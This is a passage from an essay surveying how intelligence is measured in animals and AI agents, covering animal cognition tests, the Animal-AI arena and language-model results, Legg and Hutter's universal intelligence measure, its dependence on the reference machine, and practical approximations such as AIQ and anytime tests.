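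Macphail's critics have concrete counterexamples. *Arthropod Intelligence?* cites evidence that monkeys and apes, unlike pigeons, learn visual sorting tasks faster when attending to a single feature helps. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue from research on birds that species do differ, and that some animal behaviour needs more than learned associations. But a defender can always reply that some contextual variable remains uncontrolled. *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, which is sympathetic to Macphail, concedes that this may make the hypothesis impossible to disprove.

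That makes the null hypothesis more useful as a check on test design than as a theory of animal minds. Colombo and Scarf themselves accept a difference of degree, proposing that species differ in how much a tester has to adjust the procedure before the ability appears. If a monkey learns the rule from two shapes and one response, and a pigeon needs three shapes and twenty pecks, it seems reasonable to call that a difference in ability, even if both reach the same score.

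### Is there a *g* in animals?

Researchers have looked for a general factor, *g*, both among individuals of one species and across species. These are separate questions, because species could differ on one broad dimension even if individuals within each species did not.

The evidence for a general factor within animal species is fairly weak. Matzel and colleagues (2003) gave 56 mice five learning tasks and found a factor that accounted for 38 percent of the variance. With five tests, that implies an average correlation of only about 0.22. A meta-analysis by Poirier and colleagues (2020), *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, pooled 555 correlations between tests and found an average of 0.185, less than half the usual figure for people. But many animal tests have only a few trials, which lowers correlations, so the true figure could be a good deal higher.

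Studies of chimpanzees have had mixed results. Herrmann's team later analysed individual differences in its own data and found that a single factor did not fit the data for either the chimpanzees or the children. For *Chimpanzee intelligence is heritable* (2014), Hopkins, Russell and Schaeffer gave a similar battery of tests to 99 chimpanzees. They extracted a general component and attributed about half of the variation in it to genes.

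The factor looks stronger across species. *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (Reader, Hager and Laland, 2011) counted published reports of innovation, tool use, social learning and similar behaviour in 62 primate species, and adjusted for how much researchers had studied each one. A single component accounted for over 65 percent of the variance. But Macphail's objection has some force here. A species with good hands and good eyesight will have an advantage at nearly everything a primatologist is likely to record, and that alone would make the measures correlate.

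### An arena for artificial animals

Some AI researchers wanted tests that need no language, and comparative psychologists had many. Programs had become superhuman at particular games but often failed when a problem changed slightly. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), by Benjamin Beyret and colleagues, introduced a simulated laboratory with realistic physics for giving animal tests to AI programs.

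*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes the current version. The arena is a square 40 units wide, surrounded by a white picket fence, and the agent is a ball one unit across. The agent sees the arena from its own position and can move forwards or backwards, turn six degrees left or right, do both at once, or do nothing. Green balls are food, and touching one normally ends the trial. Yellow balls are also food, but the trial continues after the agent touches one. Red balls and red zones end the trial with a loss. The experimenter builds tasks out of walls, ramps, tunnels and blocks that the agent can push.

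The score starts at zero and falls by 1/t at every step, where t is the time limit. If the limit is 250 steps, an agent that takes 100 steps to reach food worth 1 finishes with 0.6. The penalty stands in for hunger, since experimenters often withhold food from real animals before a test to make them hurry.

In the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics, a competition with more than 60 entrants, developers received the arena and its objects but not the test. The test had 300 tasks, almost all adapted from animal research, with three variants of each. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues turned 40 of the tasks, four from each of ten levels, into an online game for children aged 6 to 10. They compared 52 children with 30 of the competition's agents, after excluding children and agents that failed more than two of the four easiest tasks. The children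 got twice as much time as the agents, to allow for slower reactions.

| Level and task type | Example | Were children ahead? | Did any agent reach the average pass mark? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Food retrieval | Go to food in an open arena | No clear difference | Yes |
| 2. Preferences | Choose the better arm of a Y-shaped maze | No clear difference | Yes, most did |
| 3. Obstacles | Go round a transparent wall | Yes | No |
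| 4. Avoidance | Reach food without touching a red zone | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Spatial reasoning | Work out which wall must be hiding the food | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Generalisation | Repeat an earlier task with recoloured walls | Yes | No |
| 7. Internal modelling | Keep going while the lights are out | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Object permanence | Find food that rolled out of sight | Yes | No |
| 9. Numerosity | Choose six pieces of food over three | Yes | No |
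| 10. Causal reasoning | Push a block to free food that is out of reach | Yes | No |

The children averaged 0.61 out of a possible 1, and the agents averaged 0.34. At least six children solved every task. The two best agents, Trrrrr and ironbar, scored higher than about 22 percent of the children.

Some of the agents' failures are more informative than their average scores. Trrrrr could get round a Y-shaped fence when it started outside the Y and the food was inside, but failed when it started inside and the food was outside. The agents also did much worse at walking up to food when the walls, floor and ceiling had unfamiliar colours. Such a change doesn't affect a child who understands the task, so the agents had probably learned cues that happened to work in training.

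Measurement invariance is doubtful here too. No age group of children was reliably better than another, though with only 7 to 16 children in each group, the study could have missed a real effect of age. Performance patterns were related to how often a child played video games with a joystick, so the game was evidently measuring gaming practice, among other things. The agents also had a quite different interface, with direct readings of their own speed. These differences probably can't explain the whole gap between children and agents, because the agents kept up with the children on basic navigation, where handling the controls matters most.

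### Newer agents and language models

Voudouris, Slater and colleagues later trained Dreamer-v3, a learning program that had done well in the video game *Minecraft*, on one variant of each of the 300 tasks. It would have come 25th of 64 in the 2019 competition, even though the original entrants, unlike Dreamer-v3, had no prior exposure to the tasks. A program that did no learning and followed a few hand-written rules, such as heading for any food in view, would have come 27th. An agent that moved at random would have come 60th, one place ahead of a standard learning algorithm called PPO. The rule-following program's rank suggests that an agent can earn a fair share of the points without any of the abilities the levels are named after.

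*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested three language models that also accept images on the children's 40 tasks: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models passed some tasks in the first two levels and very few after that. They never beat the ten best competition agents, and the children were well ahead.

Macphail would have had many objections to the set-up. A model could not steer from moment to moment. It wrote batches of short commands such as "turn 90 degrees" or "go 10", and received one picture after each batch. If it turned all the way around, it never saw food that it had passed halfway through the turn. The models often lined up almost correctly and just missed. They also had at most 30 batches per task and no memory of earlier tasks, while the children could improve as they went along. The scores show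 how 2024 models performed with awkward controls, so they put a lower limit on what those models understood about objects.

By 2026 the best models did far better on animal tests in text form. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turned nine standard rodent experiments, including a water maze, a lever box and a maze with eight arms, into grids of typed characters. The instructions listed the available moves and gave some general strategy advice, but did not state the goal of any task. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 86.7 percent of trials on average, GPT-5.2-Codex in 82.2 percent and a random agent in 38 percent. The reference value for rodents was 78.9 percent.

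Those figures don't establish that a language model has overtaken rats. Bugaud estimated the rodent values from published learning curves, and no rodent took these versions of the tests. One value, 70 percent for learning to avoid a shock, comes from rats that had been exercising on a treadmill, while sedentary rats score about 53 percent. The models' averages also use the best of three ways of drawing each task. With only the standard overhead map, scores drop by about 5 to 15 points, which would put Opus 4.7 between 72 and 82, which could be above or below the rodent score. In the water maze, a real rat has to find a platform it cannot see, but the models get a map that marks the platform with a symbol.

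The results on individual tests are more convincing than the average. In the eight-armed maze, where an animal has to remember which arms it has already emptied, the best of six smaller, openly available models scored 10 percent and Opus 4.7 scored 100. On shock avoidance, most of the leading models scored between 10 and 40 percent, while one of the open models scored 95. A simple trial-and-error program scored 100 on shock avoidance but zero in every maze. Within one family of open models, scores fell as size increased, from 68 percent with 7 billion parameters to 65 with 32 billion and 59 with 72 billion. The interface had a larger effect than size. Bugaud raised a single model's score from 20 percent to 57 by changing how much history it saw, how many moves it made at a time and how the instructions were worded.

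## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Somebody had to choose the tasks for each of the tests described so far, and the choice favoured some test-takers over others. Legg and Hutter wanted a score that avoids this. Their measure, universal intelligence, covers every task that a computer could set and weights each one by a mathematical rule.

Legg and Hutter first looked for a definition in words. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), they surveyed about 70 definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula has parts for the agent, its success at reaching goals, and the range of environments.

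### Building the formula

The agent, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything that has happened so far. The agent can be a computer program or a person pressing buttons on a keyboard. The environment, written μ, is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. In the game with two fair coins, for example, if the agent guesses 2, μ assigns probability 1/4 to "two heads, reward 1".

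Adding up the agent's rewards requires deciding how much a late reward counts compared with an early one. AI researchers usually multiply a reward that is i steps away by γ^i, where γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.95, a reward of 0.7 that is ten steps away counts as about 0.42, and an agent gains little by planning more than about 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter didn't want the score to depend on a choice of γ, and whatever planning limit γ sets, some tasks require planning further ahead. They instead allowed only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment sets its own balance between early and late rewards. The agent's success in an environment, V(π, μ), is its expected total reward there, a number between 0 and 1.

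Legg and Hutter included all computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a computer could work out. The outcomes can still be random, as in the coin game. Requiring computability rules out environments with no finite description, which nobody could run as a test anyway. It doesn't seem to rule out the real world, since no known law of physics is uncomputable in this sense.

There are infinitely many such environments, so giving them all the same positive weight would make the total infinite. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simpler environments. An environment μ with Kolmogorov complexity K(μ) has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), which is the chance of writing its shortest program by tossing a coin for each bit. A shortest program of 10 bits gives a weight of 1/1,024, and one of 20 bits gives about one in a million. The reference machine accepts only programs that do not begin with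 another complete program, which keeps the total weight at or below 1.

The agent's universal intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the weighted sum of its successes:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward is at most 1. If there were only three, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits, and an agent earned rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 1 in them, its score would be 0.8/4 + 0.5/8 + 1/32, or about 0.29. Failing completely in the most complex environment would lower its score by 0.03, and in the simplest by 0.2.

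### Complexity is not difficulty

Legg and Hutter's measure gives the most weight to simple environments, which may seem odd because examiners often give more marks for harder questions. But simple environments are not always easy. Legg and Hutter call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. An environment that rewards the agent for factoring larger and larger numbers has a short program, but doing well in it is extremely hard. The intricate environment that always gives the maximum reward is complex but easy.

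Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity because they want the score to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has many possible explanations for what it has seen and must act on some of them. These are explanations of the environment, so the weights depend on the environment's complexity.

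Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player keeps the note after a "yes" and loses it after a "no". After a dozen rounds, any sensible player will be saying "yes" every time. But the questioner plans to shoot the player for saying "yes" in round 13. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter think the sensible player's choice is still the more intelligent one. This player does better on average under their measure because it gives more weight to games with shorter programs, and a game in which "yes" always pays has a shorter program than one with a fatal exception in round 13. If the exception takes 10 extra bits to describe, the fatal game counts about a thousandth as much as the ordinary one.

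### How different agents score

In another of their environments, the agent can choose "up" or "down" and sees only its rewards. In round k it receives 2^(−k) if its last two actions differed, and otherwise nothing. It must act twice before it can meet this condition, so the first possible reward is 1/8, in round 3. An agent that alternates from the start receives 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + ... = 1/4 in total.

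Legg and Hutter consider a basic learning agent that keeps a table of the average reward after each action. It picks the action with the best average 90 percent of the time and picks at random otherwise. This strategy doesn't help here, because neither action is better than the other. Once the agent settles on "up", it plays "up" 95 percent of the time (90 by choice and 5 by chance), so it changes its action in only 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5 percent of rounds. An agent that acted entirely at random would change its action in half of them.

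If the agent's table also records its last action, the agent can learn that "down" earns a reward after "up", and "up" after "down". If it still picks at random 10 percent of the time, it will then change its action in 95 percent of rounds.

The difference in total reward is much smaller than these percentages suggest. The rewards halve every round, so an agent that needs ten rounds to learn has only 1/1,024 of the total left to win. The agent with a memory also has a larger table, which takes longer to fill, so it may do slightly worse in an environment where "up" is always rewarded. Legg and Hutter argue that it has the higher universal intelligence because it can adapt to every regularity that the basic agent can, and to others. Their argument is plausible but isn't a proof, since the score also depends on how fast each agent learns.

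A third environment rewards planning. The agent is at the bottom of a playground slide. It can rest there for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Over two rounds, climbing and sliding earns a little over five times as much as resting twice. An agent that considers only its next reward will stay at the bottom, apart from occasional random climbs, while one that adds up its next two expected rewards will climb.

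Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, scores very low. It plays one game superbly but cannot pick up even trivial patterns in other environments, so Legg and Hutter rank it below the basic learning agent. Chess also has a very small weight. If the shortest program for chess were 2,000 bits long, perfect play would add at most 2^(−2000) to the score, or about 1 in 10^602. Kasparov's chess would earn him no more credit than Deep Blue's, but he could still play well if the rules changed.

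Nobody knows how a person would score on this measure. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain specialises in handling information from the senses. They thought it possible that people would score no higher than some machine learning algorithms.

The highest scorer is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI starts by assigning each computable environment μ a probability of 2^(−K(μ)) of being the one it is in. After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments in which that observation was likely and lowers the probability of the others. It then considers every possible course of action and takes the first step of the one with the highest expected reward across all the environments that remain possible.

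AIXI has the highest score by construction, because universal intelligence is the average that it maximises. But it doesn't necessarily do best in every environment. For example, it would probably say "yes" in round 13 of the game with the $10 notes. Even AIXI scores less than 1, because some environments give no reward whatever the agent does.

The score also doesn't depend on how an agent works. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for human in conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, and argued that such a machine would not be intelligent. Legg and Hutter reply that if a machine succeeds in a huge range of environments, they don't care whether it uses a clever algorithm or a table. They don't count efficiency either. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain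 was smaller.

### Nobody can compute the score

To be sure a program is the shortest for an environment, we would have to check every shorter program. Some of these run forever, and there is no general method for telling which. If we find a 300-bit program, we know the complexity is at most 300 bits, but usually not whether it is less. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists this as a major limitation of the measure.

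AIXI is incomputable too. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no program can find AIXI's actions, even by revising its guesses until it settles on the right answer. This method does work for agents whose expected reward is as close to AIXI's as we like, but we could not tell when the program had settled.

Legg and Hutter reply that they were offering a definition, and that a test is a separate project. They compare their definition to the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no pattern of any kind. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, so statisticians check for a large number of them. If we defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could construct a sequence that followed an obvious rule and still passed them all. For the same reason, they prefer an ideal that testers can only approximate to a practical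 test that developers can learn to beat.

I think this is a good defence of the definition. But the measure still gives no exact scores for real agents, which is why later researchers tried to estimate it.

### The weight of simple environments

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects that the score is biased towards agents that do well in simple environments. He points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits determine the score almost completely. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) similarly criticises the score for giving the easiest problems the highest weight, although simple problems are not always the easiest.

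Alexander's claim is safest for individual environments. No single environment above 100 bits can add more than about 4 parts in 10^31 to the score. But each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs, so the combined weight of complex environments shrinks much more slowly than their individual weights. How much of the total lies above 100 bits depends on the reference machine. The particular complex tasks that people care about, such as treating patients or running a company, still add almost nothing to the score.

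One remedy is to measure complexity relative to some background knowledge. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), a short survey by Legg and Hutter, suggests this for testers who want the score to reflect knowledge of the world. If the background already includes the rules of chess, a program for a chess environment needs only a few bits to refer to them, and chess gets a substantial weight. But somebody then has to choose the background knowledge, and the measure was meant to avoid that kind of choice.

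Alexander proposes dropping the weights and comparing two agents by a vote, in which each environment counts as a vote for the agent that earns more reward in it. Because there are infinitely many environments, we need a rule for which groups of them count as a majority. Suitable rules exist, but mathematicians have proved that nobody can write one down explicitly unless it lets a single environment decide every vote. We can therefore use this method to prove theorems about intelligence, but not to find out which of two agents is more intelligent.

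### Is the world simple?

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They find the word "simplicity" vague, and know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They accept that there can be practical reasons to prefer simple hypotheses, such as needing less computation. They also cite Sterkenburg's recent defence of Occam's razor in learning theory, which does not assume the truth is simple.

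Legg and Hutter are less open to the complaint about vagueness than most users of Occam's razor, because program length is precise once we have chosen a reference machine. The other complaint is harder to answer. Some preference for simplicity is unavoidable. Infinitely many weights can have a finite total only if nearly all of them are tiny, and there are only finitely many programs below any given length, so nearly all complex environments must get tiny weights under any scheme. But this doesn't determine how fast the weights should fall, and a particular 500-bit environment could still outweigh every 5-bit one.

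The "no free lunch" theorems give another reason not to treat all problems alike. They state that all methods do equally well on average when every possible problem of certain kinds counts equally. Some critics have concluded that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems don't apply to their measure, because its weights are uneven. A score that separates good agents from bad ones has to favour some environments over others. The weights therefore make sense as a way to score agents, but showing that they describe the world we live in takes a further argument.

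### Two agents that change places

Program lengths depend on the reference machine, so changing the machine can reverse the ranking of two agents. The following case combines an example from Leike with a trick from Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*.

An agent faces two doors and can open one. In environment 1, the left door gives a total reward of 1 and the right door gives 0. In environment 2, the rewards are swapped. Agent L always opens the left door, and agent R always opens the right. Suppose that on machine U the shortest program for environment 1 is 3 bits long, and the shortest for environment 2 is 10 bits long. If we count only these two environments, L scores 1/8 and R scores 1/1,024.

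Now we build machine V. If its input is 0, it runs environment 2. If its input starts with 1, it ignores the 1 and treats the rest as a program for U. V can do everything U can, and nearly every program is just one bit longer than before, but the program for environment 2 is now a single bit.

| | Machine U | Machine V |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest program for environment 1 | 3 bits | 4 bits |
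| Shortest program for environment 2 | 10 bits | 1 bit |
| Score of agent L | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Score of agent R | 1/1,024 | 1/2 |

L would still score lower than R on machine V if all the other environments were brought back. Their programs all start with 1, so together they have a weight of at most 1/2, and some of that weight belongs to environments that give no agent any reward. L would therefore score less than 1/2 however well it did in them, while R would score at least 1/2.

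Müller uses the same trick on a string of a million random bits. An ordinary machine needs a program of about a million bits to print the string, while a machine with a special instruction for printing it needs only one bit.

Theorists usually dismiss the choice of machine as unimportant because it changes program length by at most a fixed amount. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), the standard practice in the field is to prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. By that standard, "R is more intelligent than L" is not a result, because it is true on V and false on U.

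### Leike and Hutter's theorems

Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be when any machine is allowed.

The choice of machine does little harm in pure prediction. A program that predicts the next digit of a sequence is then shown the actual digit, whatever it guessed, so for any computable sequence a bad machine causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. If a bad machine leads it to avoid the right action, it may never discover what that action would have achieved.

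Leike and Hutter describe two ways to choose a bad machine. They call the resulting sets of initial probabilities the indifference prior and the dogmatic prior.

The indifference prior applies when only a fixed number of rounds count towards an agent's score. Suppose only one round counts, and the agent chooses between two doors. The new machine uses the first bit of every program to decide whether to swap the doors. Every environment now comes in two mirror-image versions, with programs of equal length. The reward behind the left door in one version is behind the right door in the other, so all agents get the same score. For m rounds, the machine reads m such bits, one per round. AIXI's behaviour then depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter regard this machine as unnatural because all its programs are longer than m bits, and because it stops working if the number of rounds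 that count increases.

The dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, such as "always open the left door". The prior relies on an environment that behaves exactly like the usual mixture of all environments while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates from it, a state Leike and Hutter call "hell". The new machine gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture a weight of only ε/2, where ε is a small number.

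If ε is 0.01, AIXI starts with odds of 100 to 1 that disobedience leads to hell. Obeying the policy never changes those odds, because the two possibilities look identical until AIXI disobeys. AIXI therefore expects a reward of less than 0.01 from any disobedient action. As long as it expects the policy to yield more than that, it will obey and never find out whether disobedience leads to hell.

The policy can be quite bad. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and the policy predicts only every third digit correctly. With a dogmatic prior for that policy, AIXI averages 1/3, while an agent that guessed by tossing a coin would average 1/2.

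These constructions have drastic consequences for universal intelligence:

- If we build AIXI with one machine and score it with another, its score can be as close as we like to the lowest possible, which belongs to an agent that tries to minimise its reward.
- If we keep AIXI as it is and choose the scoring machine, we can push its score below any small number while other agents score almost 1. We give nearly all the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to the maximum reward.
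- For any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a machine on which that policy scores almost as high as any agent can.

Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is entirely subjective, and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. They are right if every universal machine is equally acceptable. But the theorems do not show that rankings of real agents would differ greatly between two ordinary programming languages. Legg and Hutter expected such rankings to mostly agree, which could still be correct but has not been proved.

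Requiring a machine to be close to some ordinary one does not easily exclude the bad machines either. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run programs for the ordinary machine. To run programs for the dogmatic machine, the ordinary machine needs a description of itself, the policy and ε. A policy such as "do nothing" takes very few bits to describe, so a machine that gives doing nothing a very high intelligence score need not be especially complicated.

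Some agents eventually do well whichever reference machine is used. Leike proved this for Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. In the long run, the agent's expected future reward approaches the best available from its current position. This is a weak guarantee, because an agent can still meet it after falling into a trap where the best available reward is close to zero.

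### The search for a natural machine

The objection would be much weaker if mathematicians could show that one reference machine is the natural choice. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the machine's complexity, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions choosing the universal machine with the fewest internal states. But a designer can reduce the number of states by using more symbols, and Claude Shannon showed in 1956 that two states are enough for a universal machine. We would have to decide how to weigh states against symbols, and different decisions would give different machines.

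Müller tried to judge how natural a machine is by how easily other machines can imitate it. A contrived machine like V can imitate an ordinary one with a single bit, but the ordinary machine may need a long program to imitate the contrived one. He imagined a random walk in which each machine reads random bits and turns into whichever machine those bits make it imitate. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine, that share would measure how natural the machine was, and it would be very small for contrived machines.

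Müller proved that no such stable shares exist for the full set of machines. The set contains an endless chain of machines, each of which almost always turns into the next, so the walk can follow the chain forever and never return. He compares these machines to a computer virus, since each one imitates many slightly modified copies of itself. Stable shares do exist for some restricted sets of machines, but then we have to choose the set.

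A deeper problem is that there is no mathematical basis for deciding which string should stand for which object. We can relabel any machine's outputs, so that it prints one string wherever it used to print another, and the relabelled machine is just as good as the original. Müller argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will run into this ambiguity.

Another idea is to require the reference machine and some standard machine to be able to imitate each other with short programs. Leike and Hutter point out that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. Recent theory still leaves the choice of machine open. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which extends the framework to agents that are part of their own environment, defines complexity relative to "some reference universal monotone Turing machine". One recent proposal, which belongs with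 the C-test, uses a language model as the reference machine.

### A yardstick for superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026), which discusses AI systems far more capable than people, uses the score to describe a continuum of machine intelligence with three landmarks. Its authors include both Legg and Hutter, and most are at Google DeepMind.

The first landmark is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to mean roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. The second is artificial superintelligence (ASI), which exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Such a system would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology. The highest landmark is universal AI, which is AIXI.

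Genewein and colleagues say they do not use the score literally. They give no value of Υ for AGI or ASI, and argue that they don't need one as long as there is a significant gap between the two. The theory gives them an upper limit, and a reason to think intelligence can exceed the human level. AIXI is a method of learning that starts without any data, so we should compare it with the procedure for training a language model. To compare it with a finished model, we would have to give AIXI the same training data first.

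They also accept several of the objections. They agree that average performance over all computable worlds may not be what matters for AI systems in our world, and that the choice of machine may be a problem in practice as well as in theory. They suggest that developers could deal with the second problem by collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor on it. This may well produce useful systems, but the developers would decide which sources are interesting.

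The definitions of AGI and ASI refer to human performance, so they don't depend on the formula. The formula might not put these landmarks in the same order. If people score no higher than some simple learning algorithms, as Legg and Hutter thought possible, a program could pass the human level on Υ and still be useless for most human work. Two systems that differed enormously in medicine or engineering could also have almost the same score, because each of those tasks has so little weight.

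## Practical tests of universal intelligence and the 2011 trial with people

The formula for universal intelligence adds up an agent's success over infinitely many environments, using weights that nobody can compute, so a tester has to replace the sum with something finite. Two groups published ways to do this in 2010 and 2011. One group then gave a simplified version of its test to twenty people and to Q-learning, a simple learning algorithm from 1989. The people and the algorithm got almost the same score.

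### Drawing environments at random

A pollster can estimate a country's average income by asking a random sample of its people. Shane Legg and Joel Veness applied the same idea to environments in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They generate a program by choosing its bits at random until it is complete, run it as an environment, and record how much reward the agent earns. They do this N times and take the average:

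AIQ(π) = (1/N) · (V₁ + V₂ + ... + V_N)

Here V₁ is the reward agent π earned in the first program, and so on. AIQ stands for Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient.

The weights have disappeared from the formula because the sampling already accounts for them. Each extra bit halves a program's chance of being drawn, so short programs make up most of the sample, just as they dominate the original sum. The tester doesn't have to find the shortest program for an environment, but as a result learns only the length of one program for it and not how complex the environment is.

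Legg and Veness chose a very small programming language, BF, as the reference machine. Its eight commands move along a tape of cells, add or subtract 1, read, write, and repeat a stretch of the program. They added a ninth command that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. In each round, the program receives the agent's recent actions as input. The first symbol it writes becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the next becomes the observation. Some programs would run forever, so they discarded any that needed more than 1,000 steps in a round. About 90 percent stayed within that limit.

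The first bit of each program determines whether its rewards change sign. Suppose a program turns the number of the agent's action into its reward, so that action 4 earns 100 and action 0 earns −100. An agent that always picks 4 earns 100 in every round. If the first bit is flipped, the same agent earns −100 in every round, so its average over the two versions is zero. An agent that learns from its rewards will soon pick 4 in one version and 0 in the other, and earn nearly 100 in both. Legg and Veness ran every program both ways, which gives an agent that acts at random an expected score of zero.

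### How the agents ranked

They tested six agents, listed here from the lowest AIQ to the highest when each environment lasted 100,000 rounds:

| Agent | How it chooses |
| --- | --- |
| Random | Picks any action with equal probability |
| Freq | Picks the action with the best average reward so far, apart from occasional random tries, and ignores observations |
| Q(0) | Estimates the value of each action separately for each situation (this is basic Q-learning) |
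| Q(λ) | Also gives earlier actions some credit for a reward |
| HLQ(λ) | Also adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Builds a model of the environment and simulates possible futures, as an approximation to AIXI |

Legg and Veness expected this order. In shorter runs every learning agent scored lower, and the order stayed the same except that MC-AIXI lost its lead. MC-AIXI takes a long time to learn its model of the world, and Legg and Veness tried but failed to make it do well in short runs. So which agent scores highest can depend on the length of the test, as in Legg and Hutter's example of an agent that explores for 80 rounds before it earns much.

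Other settings mattered less. Legg and Veness tried tapes with 2, 10 and 20 symbols instead of 5, swapped the order of reward and observation, and allowed more computation per round. Larger tapes slowed all the agents' learning, but the results were otherwise similar. *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018) repeated the test and got results close to the original for Freq and the three Q-learning variants, but not for MC-AIXI, so MC-AIXI's top place is the least certain part of the ranking.

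All of these variations keep the same language, so they provide little evidence about whether a different reference machine could reverse the ranking. Legg and Veness accept that they have only one data point. They expect agents that are good with lists to do better on a machine resembling the programming language Lisp, and agents that are good with logical rules to do better on one resembling Prolog. If a tester wanted scores that reflected the real world, the best machine might simulate three-dimensional space and some elementary physics, but that would be much harder to build.

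The sample eases the worry that trivial environments alone determine the result. Nearly 40 percent of the programs had at most 10 symbols, but a substantial share had 20 or more, and many with about 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible to Legg and Veness.

A person could not take this test. At four seconds per action, 100,000 rounds with one program would take 111 hours without a break, and all 10,000 sampled programs would take about 127 years.

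### A test that can stop at any time

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed an "anytime test" for people, animals and machines, which a tester could stop at any moment. A few minutes would give a rough score, and more time would give a more accurate one. To make the test work, they had to change several parts of Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence.

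Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a short program that computes for a year before each reply would have a high weight. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replaced it with a variant of Levin's Kt, a computable measure that adds the logarithm of running time to program length. For running time, their variant uses the number of steps in the environment's slowest reply within a fixed number of rounds. A 100-bit program whose slowest reply takes 1,024 steps then has a complexity of 110. If the slowest reply takes a trillion steps, the complexity is about 140, and the program is roughly a billion times less likely to appear in the test than the first one.

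Many environments would also waste the tester's time because they give the same reward whatever the agent does. Others include a trap like the "hell" in Leike and Hutter's proofs. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore admit only *reward-sensitive* environments, in which the agent always has at least two courses of action that lead to different total rewards within a set number of steps. The agent may still make mistakes it can't undo, such as going through the wrong door and never getting back, as long as its later actions still affect its rewards. They rejected a stricter rule that would make every mistake reversible, because many real environments don't let agents undo their mistakes, and agents that always can tend to be greedier and less reflective.

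Draughts is not reward-sensitive, because a player can reach positions where every move loses against a good opponent. A tester could fix this by giving more points for losing in 45 moves than for losing in 25.

Legg and Hutter cap an environment's total reward at 1, which causes problems in a short test. An environment typically gives most of that reward early, so the average reward per step shrinks towards zero as the test goes on. Rewards are also never negative, so even a random agent's total keeps growing. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe removed the cap, let each reward range from −1 to 1, and averaged rewards over steps. They also required environments to be *balanced*, meaning that a random agent's expected average reward is zero.

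In one of their examples, a robot sees three positions, with a white ball at one and a black ball at another, and presses one of three buttons, one for each position. The button at the white ball gives a reward of 1, the button at the black ball gives −1, and the third gives 0. Four arrangements are equally likely: empty-white-black, empty-black-white, white-empty-black and white-black-empty. A robot that always presses the left button averages 1/2, because the white ball is there half the time and the black ball never is. Always pressing the middle or the right button averages −1/4. Pressing at random averages (1/2 − 1/4 − 1/4)/3 = 0, so the environment is balanced. A robot that always presses the button at the white ball gets 1 every time.

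### Adapting to the subject

By Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's estimate, about 16 of the simplest environments would carry 95 percent of the weight in a straightforward sample. That would be a poor test for anyone who finds all 16 easy. Their test instead begins with very simple environments and adjusts to the subject, as some computerised exams do. If the current complexity level is ξ and the agent's average reward in an environment is R, the next level is

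ξ + ξ · R/2

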